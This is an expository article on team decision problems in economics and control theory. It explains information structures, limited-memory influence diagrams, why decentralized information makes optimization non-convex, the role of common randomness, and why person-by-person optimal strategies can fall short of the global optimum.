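# Person-by-person optimality in team decision problems: why improving one policy at a time can stop short of the best joint strategy

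## Team decision problems and how they are written down

In a team decision problem, several decision makers share one utility function, but each acts on their own information. They want the same outcome and have the same prior beliefs about the world, so they have nothing to bargain over. They differ in what they control and what they know when they act. The managers of a firm can form such a team, as can the control stations of a power grid, each of which reads only its own instruments.

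Economists, control engineers and computer scientists study how a team should choose its rules of action in advance. They usually search for good rules by improving one at a time while holding the others fixed. This search can stop at a plan that no member can improve alone, which team theorists call person-by-person optimal. Two members might still improve such a plan by changing their rules together.

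### Origins

The theory began with the economist Jacob Marschak, who worked on the value of information after he stepped down as director of the Cowles Commission, a research group in mathematical economics, in 1948. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Jacob Marschak* (2024), his interest in communication and its limits led him to a simplification of game theory that he called the theory of teams. He presented it in French at a Paris colloquium in May 1952 and in English in 1954. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) described the team as a particularly simple form of organization and its study as the first step in a big task. He also credited the logistics branch of the US Office of Naval Research with encouraging work on organizations.

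Marschak did much of the later work with his student Roy Radner. Radner and Marschak (1955), *Team Decision Problems*, circulated as a discussion paper for seven years before it appeared in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962, under Radner's name alone. A draft of the second chapter of their book, Marschak and Radner (1958), *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*, circulated fourteen years before the whole book appeared in 1972. In a later dictionary entry, Radner (2018) placed the theory between individual decision under uncertainty and the theory of games. Progress after the book was slow, for both conceptual and technical reasons, and Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, date the substantial advances to the last two decades.

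### A shipyard with two docks

*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) adapts a shipyard example from Marschak and Radner's book. A firm has a new dock and an old, less efficient one, and it sells ships in two markets, West and East, each with its own manager. Each manager negotiates privately over one ship and must accept or reject the price offered without knowing the other manager's price. Before either negotiation starts, a dock supervisor decides whether to move some equipment from the new dock to the old one, in case the firm needs both. Moving it lowers the cost of building in the old dock and raises the cost in the new one. Both managers learn what the supervisor did.

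All three want the firm to profit and would gladly share what they know, but the timing prevents it. The supervisor has to act before any price exists. Each manager has to answer a customer while the other is still negotiating, and whether a middling price is worth taking depends on whether the other ship will occupy the good dock. They can, however, meet beforehand and agree on rules, for instance that West accepts only high prices while East accepts any. The team's decision problem is to choose those rules well.

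Lack of time can keep team members from sharing information. Detwarasiti and Shachter add that the record keeping may be impractical, and that a firm may want to give some members simple rules even when fuller information is available.

### States, observations, policies and utility

A team decision problem has a state of the world $\omega$, which covers everything the team does not control (here, the two prices), and a probability $P(\omega)$ for each state. The team makes $n$ decisions. Whoever makes decision $i$ sees an observation $y_i$ and chooses an action $a_i$. The problem's information structure describes who knows what when deciding, including whether earlier actions affect what later deciders see. A utility function $U(\omega, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ gives the value of the outcome to the team as a whole.

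A policy is a rule for one decision. In its general form it is a set of probabilities $\delta_i(a_i \mid y_i)$, one for each action given each observation; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on a single action. A strategy $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$ is the full set of policies, and its expected utility is

$$EU(\delta) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega) \sum_{a_1,\dots,a_n} U(\omega, a_1,\dots,a_n) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i(a_i \mid y_i).$$

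We multiply the policies because any members who randomize do so independently. A strategy is globally optimal if no other strategy has a higher expected utility.

*Team Decision Theory*, a tutorial for control engineers by Mahajan and Yüksel, gives a small example with three states and two members. Control engineers usually minimize a loss, so lower numbers are better here. One member chooses up or down and can tell only whether the state is $\omega_1$. The other chooses left or right and can tell only whether it is $\omega_3$.

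| State | Probability | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega_1$ | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| $\omega_2$ | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $\omega_3$ | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each member has two possible observations and two actions, so each has four deterministic policies and the team has sixteen deterministic strategies. In the best strategy, the first member plays up in $\omega_1$ and down otherwise, and the second plays left in $\omega_3$ and right otherwise. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This strategy achieves the lowest loss in every row, so a single person who saw the state exactly could do no better.

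That is luck, and it no longer holds if the losses for up and down in $\omega_2$ are swapped. The ideal actions are then up and right in $\omega_2$ but down and left in $\omega_3$. The first member cannot tell those states apart, so must play the same action in both. Someone who saw the state could still get the loss down to 0.3, but the team can now do no better than 0.7, which it achieves when the first member always plays up and the second keeps the old policy. The difference of 0.4 comes from not sharing information, and no choice of policies can remove it. This shortfall differs from the one that arises when a team settles on a strategy worse than the best its information allows.

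### Static and dynamic teams

A team is called static if every observation depends only on the state, as in the three-state example, where neither member's actions change what the other sees. A team is dynamic if at least one member's information depends on what another member has done. The shipyard team is dynamic because both managers see whether the supervisor has moved the equipment. In a dynamic team, $y_i$ in the formula above is a function of the earlier actions as well as of $\omega$.

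The definitions rest on a model by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) sets out both the model and the distinction. Each decision maker in the model acts exactly once, so a controller who acts at ten moments counts as ten decision makers, who may or may not know what their predecessors knew. Mahajan and Yüksel consider only sequential systems, where the order of the decisions is fixed in advance, as it is in the shipyard.

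In a dynamic team, an action can directly affect the outcome and also change what another member learns. Choosing an action partly for what it lets another member infer is called signalling, and it makes many dynamic problems far harder than static ones.

### Perfect recall and limited information

A team has perfect recall if every decision is taken knowing all earlier decisions and everything observed when they were taken. Liu and Ihler (2012), in *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making*, put the condition formally. Write $\mathrm{pa}(d)$ for the set of things known at decision $d$. Then there must be an ordering $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of the decisions such that

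$$\{d_j\} \cup \mathrm{pa}(d_j) \subseteq \mathrm{pa}(d_i) \quad \text{whenever } j < i.$$

Decision analysts usually assume this of a single rational person. When it holds, one can find the best strategy by backward induction, which means choosing the last decision for every possible history, then the one before it, and so on back to the first.

The shipyard fails the condition because whichever manager comes last knows the supervisor's decision but not the other manager's price or answer. Poor memory does not cause this failure. In one of the information patterns that Mahajan and Yüksel list, every control station remembers all its own measurements and actions, but the stations share nothing, so the team as a whole still lacks perfect recall.

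### Drawing who sees what

Decision analysts had long drawn problems of this sort as influence diagrams, graphs that show uncertainties, decisions and payoffs as nodes. In the traditional version the reader takes for granted that nothing is forgotten. Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, dropped that assumption in 2001 and named the result the limited-memory influence diagram, or LIMID. (Other researchers had studied such diagrams in 1994 as "decision networks".)

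A LIMID has chance nodes, drawn as circles, decision nodes, drawn as squares, and utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, whose values add up to the team's utility. The arrows between nodes never form a loop. An arrow into a chance node means that its probabilities depend on the node the arrow comes from, and an arrow into a utility node means that its payoff does. An arrow into a decision node means that the decider knows the value of the node the arrow comes from and may act on it. The decider cannot use the value of any node that has no arrow into the decision node.

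The shipyard's diagram has circles for the two prices, squares for the three decisions and a diamond for profit. No arrow enters the supervisor's square. West's and East's squares each have two incoming arrows, one from their own price and one from the supervisor's decision. Every circle and square has an arrow to profit. Another arrow joins the East price to the West price because the two may be correlated. If they are, a manager who hears a high price has some evidence about what the other has heard. The missing arrows, such as one from the West price to East's decision, show the limits on information.

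Lauritzen and Nilsson's example has only one decision maker. A breeder keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, for much less if it is diseased. In each of the first three months, a vet runs an imperfect test for the disease, and the breeder decides whether to pay for an injection. If the breeder keeps records, the third decision can depend on three test results and two earlier treatments. That decision then has 32 possible histories and $2^{32}$ deterministic policies, more than four billion. If he keeps no records, he knows only the pig's age and the latest result, and each month's decision has four deterministic policies. He may earn less without records, but the problem is small enough to handle, and the number of policies for each decision does not grow as months are added.

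### Several players or one forgetful person

The breeder without records and the shipyard with three employees have the same kind of diagram, which suggests that any team problem can be read in two ways.

A team decision problem can be treated as a game in which every player receives the same payoff. A Nash equilibrium of a game is a choice of policies, one or more for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In a game with identical payoffs, a Nash equilibrium is the same as a person-by-person optimal strategy. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, note that every globally optimal team strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but that a Nash equilibrium may not be globally optimal.

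A team decision problem can also be read as the problem of a single person who makes every decision and forgets things between them. Detwarasiti and Shachter prefer this reading, which makes the description independent of who the members are, so an analyst can compare information structures without first assigning jobs to employees. The choice of reading does not change the set of strategies or their expected utilities. It does affect what counts as an equilibrium, because the changes a single player can make depend on which decisions that player owns. A player who owns two decisions may change both policies at once.

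### Why some deterministic strategy is always among the best

A team with finitely many possible actions and observations never needs to randomize. It has no opponent, whereas a player in a game of opposed interests may need to randomize to avoid being predictable.

To see why, take any strategy and hold every policy fixed except $\delta_i$. Each term of the expected utility contains exactly one factor from that policy, so the whole sum can be regrouped as

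$$EU(\delta) = \sum_{y_i} \sum_{a_i} \delta_i(a_i \mid y_i)\, G_i(y_i, a_i),$$

where $G_i$ collects everything that does not involve $\delta_i$. For each observation the inner sum is a weighted average of the numbers $G_i(y_i, a_i)$, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So the member can always play an action with the largest $G_i$, and the team loses nothing. Now do the same for the next decision, with the new policy in place, and carry on until no policy is random. The resulting deterministic strategy is at least as good as the one at the start. There are finitely many deterministic strategies, so one of them is the best of its kind, and by this argument no randomized strategy beats it.

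Detwarasiti and Shachter prove a version of this result, as do Liu and Ihler. Mahajan and Yüksel trace the underlying point to work by the statistician David Blackwell in 1964. The result holds for both static and dynamic teams, but it depends on each policy being used only once, which is why the breeder above has a separate policy for each month.

The result also means that, in principle, we can always find an optimal strategy by listing every deterministic strategy, computing the expected utility of each and keeping the best. Detwarasiti and Shachter consider this usually impractical. A single yes-or-no decision based on ten yes-or-no observations already has $2^{1024}$ deterministic policies, and the number of deterministic strategies for the team is the product of the number of policies for each decision.

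## Why limited shared information makes the problem non-convex

Listing every strategy is usually impractical, so people start from one strategy, improve it a little at a time and stop when they find no further improvement. This leads to the best strategy if expected utility has a single peak over the space of strategies. For many teams it has several, because the members cannot coordinate their actions freely.

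### Convex sets, concave functions and saddle points

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex and a ring is not. A function $f$ on a convex set is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line joining two of its points, that is, if

$$f(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \ge \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(y) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

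Maximizing a concave function $f$ over a convex set is called a convex problem because the equivalent minimization problem has a convex function. In a convex problem, every local maximum is also a global maximum. If some point $y$ were higher than a local maximum $x$, then because $f$ is concave, it would exceed $f(x)$ everywhere on the line segment between $x$ and $y$, including at points arbitrarily close to $x$, so $x$ could not be a local maximum.

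At a saddle point, a function is level to first order but rises in some directions and falls in others, like the ground at the middle of a mountain pass. Concave functions have no saddle points.

The randomized strategies of a team always form a convex set, because averaging two probability distributions gives another probability distribution. If the problem is non-convex when written in terms of policies, the non-convexity must therefore come from the expected utility.

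### Two people, two choices

Liu and Ihler illustrate this with a very small team. Two members each choose 0 or 1, and neither sees anything, including the other's choice. The team gets 1 if both choose 1, 0.5 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which they choose 1. Then

$$EU(p,q) = pq + 0.5(1-p)(1-q) = 1.5pq - 0.5p - 0.5q + 0.5.$$

For fixed $q$, this is a straight line in $p$ with slope $1.5q - 0.5$. The member who controls $p$ should therefore choose $p = 1$ if $q$ is above 1/3 and $p = 0$ if it is below. At exactly 1/3, the choice makes no difference. The same holds with $p$ and $q$ exchanged.

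| | $q=0$ | $q=1/3$ | $q=2/3$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| $p=1/3$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $p=2/3$ | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $p=1$ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Within each row and each column of the table, expected utility changes in equal steps. Along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then rises to 1/2 and then to 1. So the function is linear in each variable but not concave in the two together. At $p = q = 1/2$, the midpoint between "both 0" and "both 1", expected utility is 0.375, but concavity would require at least 0.75, the average of the two ends.

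The landscape has two peaks, of height 1 at $p=q=1$ and 0.5 at $p=q=0$. The lower one is a genuine peak, since every other strategy with both $p$ and $q$ below 2/3 is worse than 0.5. Between them lies a saddle. Writing $p = 1/3 + a$ and $q = 1/3 + b$ turns the formula into

$$EU = \tfrac{1}{3} + 1.5\,ab,$$

so at $p=q=1/3$ the value is 1/3. It rises if both members shift in the same direction and falls if they shift in opposite directions. Two members who start at "both 0" and move towards "both 1" in small equal steps lose utility until they reach 1/3, and they are no better off than at the start until they pass 2/3.

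Larger teams have the same difficulty. As the regrouped formula in the previous section shows, expected utility is linear in any single policy, so its matrix of second derivatives has zeros along the diagonal. The matrix's eigenvalues, which measure curvature in different directions, therefore add up to zero. If the function curves downward in one direction, it must curve upward in another. It can be concave only if it does not curve at all, in which case expected utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each policy, and the team has nothing to coordinate.

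### The same problem seen through joint distributions

We can also describe the two members' behaviour by the probabilities of the four outcomes, $x_{11}$, $x_{10}$, $x_{01}$ and $x_{00}$. Expected utility is then $x_{11} + 0.5x_{00}$, which is linear and therefore concave. The problem is still non-convex because the set of distributions that the members can produce is not convex.

All possible distributions over four outcomes form a tetrahedron with one certain outcome at each corner. Two members who choose separately can produce only those in which $x_{11} = pq$, $x_{10} = p(1-q)$ and so on, which means that

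$$x_{11}\,x_{00} = x_{10}\,x_{01}.$$

These distributions form a curved sheet inside the tetrahedron. The corners "both 1" and "both 0" lie on the sheet, but the point halfway between them does not, because the left side of the equation is 1/4 there and the right side is 0. To produce that mixture, the members must both choose 0 half the time and both choose 1 the other half. If each tosses a coin privately, they will disagree half the time. They need common randomness, a random signal that both see and that is independent of the state of the world, such as one coin toss that both watch before they part.

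Expected utility is linear in the outcome probabilities for any team, because it is the sum of utilities weighted by those probabilities. Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, state this result for teams that act repeatedly and minimize a long-run cost. That cost is linear in the strategy's occupation measure, which lists the discounted probability of each combination of joint history and joint action. The set of distributions that members can reach varies from team to team.

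### What common randomness adds

Suppose the members see a common signal $z$ and have agreed on a strategy $\delta^z$ for each of its values. The expected utility of the whole arrangement is

$$\sum_z P(z)\, EU(\delta^z),$$

an average of the utilities of ordinary strategies. In the example the half-and-half mixture is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the members would do at least as well to drop the signal and always use the best $\delta^z$. Common randomness fills in the missing points between existing strategies, which makes the set of reachable distributions convex, but none of the new points is better than the best of the old ones.

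Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, prove this for static teams in general, including those with continuous observations and actions. They represent a strategy by its strategic measure, the joint distribution of state, observations and actions that it produces. If members randomize independently, the set of strategic measures is not convex. If members may also mix strategies using a common signal with any distribution, the set is convex, and its extreme points (those that do not lie between two others) are exactly the measures of deterministic strategies. The lowest achievable cost is the same whether members randomize independently, also use a common signal, or use only deterministic strategies.

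Yüksel and Saldi also state that a single common signal, fixed in advance, does not make the set convex. In the two-person example, this is true if the signal is one fair coin. The members can choose "both 1" half the time and "both 0" otherwise, but they cannot choose "both 1" a quarter of the time and "both 0" the rest. Some fixed signals do allow every mixture, however. If both members see the same number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they can obtain any mixture by dividing the range in the right proportions.

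The signal must also be independent of what the members observe. Suppose two members each see the result of their own fair coin toss and then choose 0 or 1. The team wins if the choices match, except when both coins show heads, when the choices must differ. To win in the other three cases, a deterministic strategy must have both members choose the same number whatever they see, so it loses when both see heads. Deterministic strategies therefore win at most three-quarters of the time, and common randomness cannot improve on that.

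Yet there is a joint rule that always wins. It makes one member's choice 0 or 1 with equal probability and sets the other's to match or differ as required. Under this rule each member's own choice, taken alone, is a fair coin toss whatever the other has seen. Physicists call this property the no-signalling condition, and control theorists had tended to treat it as equivalent to having no communication. Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, dispute that. They show that members can carry out some rules of this kind if a mediator sees both observations before sending the common signal, or if one member sends the other a message. Either arrangement gives the team information that it was not supposed to have. With an independent signal, the members can reach only mixtures of separately randomized strategies,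 and for two members with two observations and two actions each, the corners of that set are the sixteen deterministic strategies. (Shared quantum systems reach somewhat further. According to *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022), they yield a convex set that contains every common-randomness strategy and lies within the no-signalling set.)

Common randomness can help when the team must also keep some average within a limit. Suppose one member in the two-person example may choose 1 at most half the time. With private randomization, the team can do no better than 0.5, which it can get by always choosing "both 0". With a shared coin, it can choose "both 1" on heads and "both 0" on tails, which satisfies the limit and yields 0.75 on average.

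Khan and Subramanian study teams with such constraints, including communication networks that must keep several long-run costs within bounds. They note that joint randomization is in general necessary for strong duality, the property that a constraint can be replaced by a suitable penalty for violating it without changing the optimal value. In the example, the right penalty is 0.5 per unit of probability above the limit, with an equal reward per unit below it. "Both 1" is then worth $1 - 0.25$ and "both 0" is worth $0.5 + 0.25$. The penalized problem therefore has an optimal value of 0.75, which the team can reach within the limit only by using the shared coin.

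### Why perfect recall removes the difficulty

Nearly every problem with more than one decision has a non-concave expected utility when we write it in terms of policies, including the problems of a single person who remembers everything. To see this, change the example so that the second member sees the first member's choice. The second policy now has two parts, the probability $r_1$ of choosing 1 after a 1 and the probability $r_0$ of choosing 1 after a 0, and

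$$EU = p\,r_1 + 0.5(1-p)(1-r_0).$$

The product $p\,r_1$ makes the objective non-concave, but the problem is still easy to solve backwards. The best reply to a 1 is 1, and the best reply to a 0 is 0. With those replies, the first member gets a payoff of 1 from choosing 1 and 0.5 from choosing 0, and so chooses 1. This method works because it finds the best reply to every possible first choice, including those the first member never makes under the current strategy.

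The second member can now make the reply depend on the first choice in any way, so the team can produce every distribution in the tetrahedron. For example, to produce the half-and-half mixture, the first member tosses a coin and the second copies the choice. The tetrahedron is convex, and maximizing $x_{11} + 0.5x_{00}$ over it is a linear program, for which fast and reliable methods exist. Yüksel and Saldi prove more generally that, with perfect recall, the strategic measures form a convex set.

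Planners have long used this change of variables for Markov decision processes, in which a decider sees the current state of a system at each step and the next state depends only on that state and the action. Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams*, describe a machine that its owner can maintain at each time $t$, at some cost, or leave alone at the risk of a breakdown. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the machine is in state $s$ and the owner takes action $a$, and let $\mu_t(s,a,s')$ be the probability that this happens and the machine then moves to state $s'$. The owner maximizes

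$$\sum_t \sum_{s,a,s'} \mu_t(s,a,s')\, r(s,a,s')$$

subject to

$$\mu_t(s,a,s') = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu_t(s,a), \qquad \sum_{s,a}\mu_t(s,a,s') = \mu_{t+1}(s').$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and the known probabilities $P$ describe how the machine behaves. The last equation makes the probability of arriving in a state equal to the probability of being there at the next step. All the constraints are linear when the starting state is fixed. The owner recovers the policy by dividing $\mu_t(s,a)$ by the total probability of state $s$.

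Now suppose the owner sees only an imperfect reading $o$ of the machine's state and keeps no records. The action may depend on $o$ but not on $s$, so the probabilities must satisfy

$$\mu_t(s,o,a) = \mu_t(s,o)\,\delta_t(a \mid o).$$

Both factors on the right are unknown, because $\mu_t(s,o)$ depends on earlier policies. The constraint is therefore no longer linear, and the set of distributions that satisfy it is in general not convex. When the owner could see the state, the corresponding equation contained $\delta_t(a \mid s)$ and only defined the policy, so it did not restrict the distributions.

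Parmentier and colleagues show exactly which influence diagrams avoid non-convexity. They work with probabilities over small groups of variables, because the full joint distribution is usually too large to handle. They call a diagram soluble if one can take the decisions in some order and choose each policy without knowing the policies still to be chosen. This covers all diagrams with perfect recall and some without. If a diagram is soluble, one can choose the groups so that the set of probabilities the allowed strategies can produce is convex, whatever numbers the analyst puts into the diagram. For any diagram that is not soluble, some numbers make the set non-convex however one chooses the groups.

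### Limited information can leave a problem convex

The difficulty also disappears in many problems where the actions are quantities, such as how much to produce. A policy then assigns a number to each observation, and we can average two policies by averaging the numbers instead of mixing probabilities. Evstigneev and colleagues show that limited information is then only a linear constraint. In the earlier three-state example, one member could not tell $\omega_2$ from $\omega_3$. If that member were choosing a quantity $x_1$, the limit on information would be the equation $x_1(\omega_2) = x_1(\omega_3)$. If two policies satisfy it, so does their average. In general, a member's action has to equal its own conditional average given what the member observes:

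$$x_i - E[x_i \mid y_i] = 0.$$

Evstigneev and colleagues credit this way of writing the constraint to the mathematician R. T. Rockafellar. Under their conditions, it also yields shadow prices on information, which have the same role as the price on the constraint in the shared-coin example.

The problem as a whole is convex if the objective is concave in all the actions together, the feasible actions form convex sets, and no action affects what anyone observes. For a team that wants its two quantities to add up to an uncertain demand $\omega$, the utility $-(x_1 + x_2 - \omega)^2$ is concave in $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. Letting the two members of Liu and Ihler's team choose fractions between 0 and 1 would not make their problem convex, because their objective, $1.5x_1x_2 - 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.5$, has the same saddle as before.

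Yüksel and Saldi show that a team's problem can be convex even when its objective is not convex in every state. One of their examples minimizes a cost that is a sum of squares in nine tenths of the states and a sum of square roots, which is not convex, in the remaining tenth. The two members cannot tell that tenth from most of the other states. The cost is convex when averaged over the states they cannot tell apart, and so is the team's problem.

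In a dynamic team, averaging two policies may change the observations too, so a concave utility no longer guarantees a convex problem.

### Liu and Ihler's dual formula

Liu and Ihler give a single formula that covers problems with and without perfect recall and shows where concavity can fail. Let $x$ stand for all the chance and decision variables together. Utilities must be positive, which we can arrange by adding a constant. Write $\theta(x)$ for the logarithm of the utility times the probabilities of the chance variables, so that the expected utility of a strategy is

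$$\sum_x e^{\theta(x)} \prod_{i \in D} \delta_i(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}),$$

where $D$ is the set of decisions and $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ is what the decider sees at decision $i$. The logarithm of the maximum expected utility, MEU, is then

$$\log \mathrm{MEU} = \max_{\tau} \Big\{ \langle \theta, \tau \rangle + H(x;\tau) - \sum_{i \in D} H(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)};\tau) \Big\}.$$

The maximum is over all joint distributions $\tau$ of the variables, including distributions that no strategy could produce. The term $\langle \theta, \tau \rangle$, the average of $\theta$ under $\tau$, is linear in $\tau$ and grows as $\tau$ puts more weight on outcomes that are both likely and useful. The term $H(x;\tau)$ is the entropy of $\tau$, a concave measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Each term in the last sum is a conditional entropy,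 the average uncertainty left about an action once we know what its decision maker saw. Conditional entropy is also concave, but the formula subtracts it, which makes its contribution convex.

We can derive the formula in two steps. For a fixed strategy, a standard identity for the logarithm of a sum gives

$$\log EU(\delta) = \max_\tau \Big\{ \langle \theta,\tau\rangle + \sum_{i \in D} E_\tau[\log \delta_i(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})] + H(x;\tau) \Big\}.$$

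For a fixed $\tau$, the policy $\delta_i$ that maximizes the average of $\log \delta_i$ is the conditional distribution $\tau(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$, and the maximum is minus the conditional entropy. The conditional distributions of the best $\tau$ therefore form an optimal strategy.

The total entropy is the sum of each variable's entropy conditional on all earlier variables. With perfect recall, the decider sees all the variables that come before a decision, so the subtracted term cancels that decision's conditional entropy in the sum. Only the conditional entropies of the chance variables remain, so the objective is concave.

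When the decider knows less, the subtracted entropy is at least as large as the part it should cancel, because knowing less of what came before an action generally leaves more uncertainty about it. The excess is the conditional mutual information between the action and the earlier variables the decider did not see. It measures how much $\tau$ makes the action depend on those unseen variables, and it penalizes that dependence. Liu and Ihler point out that the objective may become non-concave if the subtracted terms outweigh the rest.

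In the two-person example they do. Mismatched choices have zero utility, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so $\tau$ must put all its probability on the matched outcomes. Let $t$ be the probability of "both 1". Neither member sees anything, and the objective becomes

$$-(1-t)\log 2 \; + \; t\log t + (1-t)\log(1-t).$$

At $t=1$ this equals $\log 1$ and at $t=0$ it equals $\log 0.5$, the logarithms of the two peaks. It reaches its minimum between them, at $t=1/3$, where it equals $\log(1/3)$, the logarithm of the value at the saddle. If the second member sees the first member's choice, the last two terms vanish, leaving $-(1-t)\log 2$, which increases linearly from the worse solution to the better one.

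### Adding recall to get an upper bound

Liu and Ihler also restate the result with a constraint in place of the penalty. They use the concave objective for perfect recall but restrict $\tau$ to distributions in which each action is independent of the earlier variables its decider did not see, given those the decider did see. This set is not convex. Removing the restriction is equivalent to giving every decider perfect recall, and they describe this as a "convex" relaxation of the original problem. The original strategies all remain available, so the relaxed optimum is an upper bound on what the real team can achieve.

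The bound is exact in the two-person example because the second member can pick 1 without seeing the first choice. In other problems it can be loose, and it depends on the order in which information accumulates. In the three-state example with the up and down losses swapped in $\omega_2$, the team's lowest expected loss was 0.7. Since we are minimizing a loss, the relaxation gives a lower bound. If the member who chooses up or down goes first and the other learns everything that member knew and did, the bound is 0.6. In the opposite order it is 0.3, the same as the lowest expected loss for someone who sees the state.

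A relaxed problem can also be very large, as it is when the pig breeder keeps full records. Parmentier and colleagues therefore add information more sparingly. In the maintenance problem with imperfect readings, they first dropped the non-linear constraint, which in effect lets the owner see the machine's true state. On randomly generated problems with 20 time steps, the average bound was about 5 to 13 percent above the best strategy they found. They then added linear constraints that let the owner see only the previous state, the previous action and the current reading. With these constraints and tighter numerical limits on the probabilities, the gap shrank to about 1 to 4 percent.

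## Person-by-person optimality, local maxima and equilibrium

A team can learn from an upper bound how much it might still gain, but not which rule to change. The usual check is for person-by-person optimality, which holds when no member could improve the strategy by changing only their own rule. Marschak and Radner called such a strategy "person-by-person satisfactory", a term Detwarasiti and Shachter still use. Their term is more cautious, since a strategy can pass this check and still be far below the team's best.

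### Checking one observation at a time

Suppose for now that each member makes one decision. As before, expected utility with the other policies fixed is a sum of terms $\delta_i(a_i \mid y_i)\,G_i(y_i,a_i)$, where $G_i(y_i,a_i)$ is the probability that member $i$ sees $y_i$ times the expected utility of then taking action $a_i$. A strategy is person-by-person optimal if, for every member $i$, every observation $y_i$ and every action $a_i$ that the member sometimes takes after seeing it,

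$$G_i(y_i,a_i) = \max_{a'} G_i(y_i,a').$$

In words, each action must maximize expected utility given the observation and the other members' policies. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that this condition holds exactly when no other policy for member $i$ would do better, since any probability placed on a worse action lowers the sum.

The check therefore takes little computation. In the earlier yes-or-no decision, the member has $2^{1024}$ deterministic policies but needs only 2,048 values of $G_i$, two for each of the 1,024 possible observations.

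The condition places no restriction on what members would do after observations that never occur, because $G_i$ is then zero for every action. This can matter even with perfect recall. In the two-person example, where "both 1" is worth 1 and "both 0" is worth 0.5, suppose the second member sees the first member's choice. If the first chooses 0 and the second plans to choose 0 whatever happens, the first would only lose by switching. The second would gain nothing by planning to answer 1 with 1, because the first never chooses 1. The strategy is therefore person-by-person optimal, but it yields 0.5, half of what the team would get by using backward induction.

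Written out for whole policies, the condition is

$$EU(\delta) \ge EU(\delta_i', \delta_{-i}) \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ and every policy } \delta_i',$$

where $\delta_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium when every player receives $U$. Globally optimal strategies satisfy it, so every finite team has at least one person-by-person optimal strategy. A strategy that fails the check is certainly not the best, but one that passes may or may not be.

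### Stationary points, local maxima and global maxima

A local maximum is at least as good as every strategy close to it, including those in which several members have changed their policies slightly. A stationary point meets a weaker requirement, that no small change brings a gain in proportion to its size. To see how both relate to person-by-person optimality, move a fraction $t$ of the way from $\delta$ towards some other strategy $\delta'$. Because expected utility is linear in each policy, its initial rate of change is

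$$\frac{d}{dt}\,EU\big(\delta + t(\delta'-\delta)\big)\Big|_{t=0} = \sum_i \big[EU(\delta_i',\delta_{-i}) - EU(\delta)\big].$$

Each term on the right is what one member would gain by switching completely while the others keep their policies. If the strategy is person-by-person optimal, no term is positive, so the strategy is stationary. If some member could gain by switching, the rate is positive when only that member moves, so the strategy is not stationary. Therefore, in a finite team with a separate policy for each decision, the person-by-person optimal strategies are exactly the stationary points.

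By the same linearity, every local maximum is person-by-person optimal. If a member could gain $g > 0$ by switching policies, mixing in the new policy with probability $t$ would gain $tg$. This gain is positive for any $t > 0$, so better strategies would exist arbitrarily close to the current one.

The converse fails at the saddle point of the two-person example, where both members choose 1 with probability 1/3. Neither member can change the team's expected payoff alone, but if both raise their probability by 0.1, it increases by 0.015.

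| Both choose 1 with probability | Expected utility | Person-by-person optimal (stationary) | Local maximum | Global maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | yes | no | no |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | no | no | no |

As the last two rows show, a strategy that passes the check can be worse than one that fails it.

The failure at the saddle comes from ties, not from randomizing. Suppose the team gets 1 if both members choose 1 and 0 otherwise, so that expected utility is $pq$. At "both 0" neither member can gain alone, but if each chooses 1 with a small probability $t$, the team gains $t^2$. If every member would strictly lose by any change of policy, the strategy is a local maximum, because the losses from a small change are proportional to its size, while any benefit from moving together is at most proportional to its square.

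In the literature on LIMIDs, Lauritzen and Nilsson call a strategy a "local maximum strategy" when no change to a single policy improves it. By that definition, the saddle is a local maximum. The argument from linearity also depends on the kind of policy. If members choose quantities, and two policies count as close when their quantities are close, a strategy can be a local maximum even if one member would gain from a large change in quantity.

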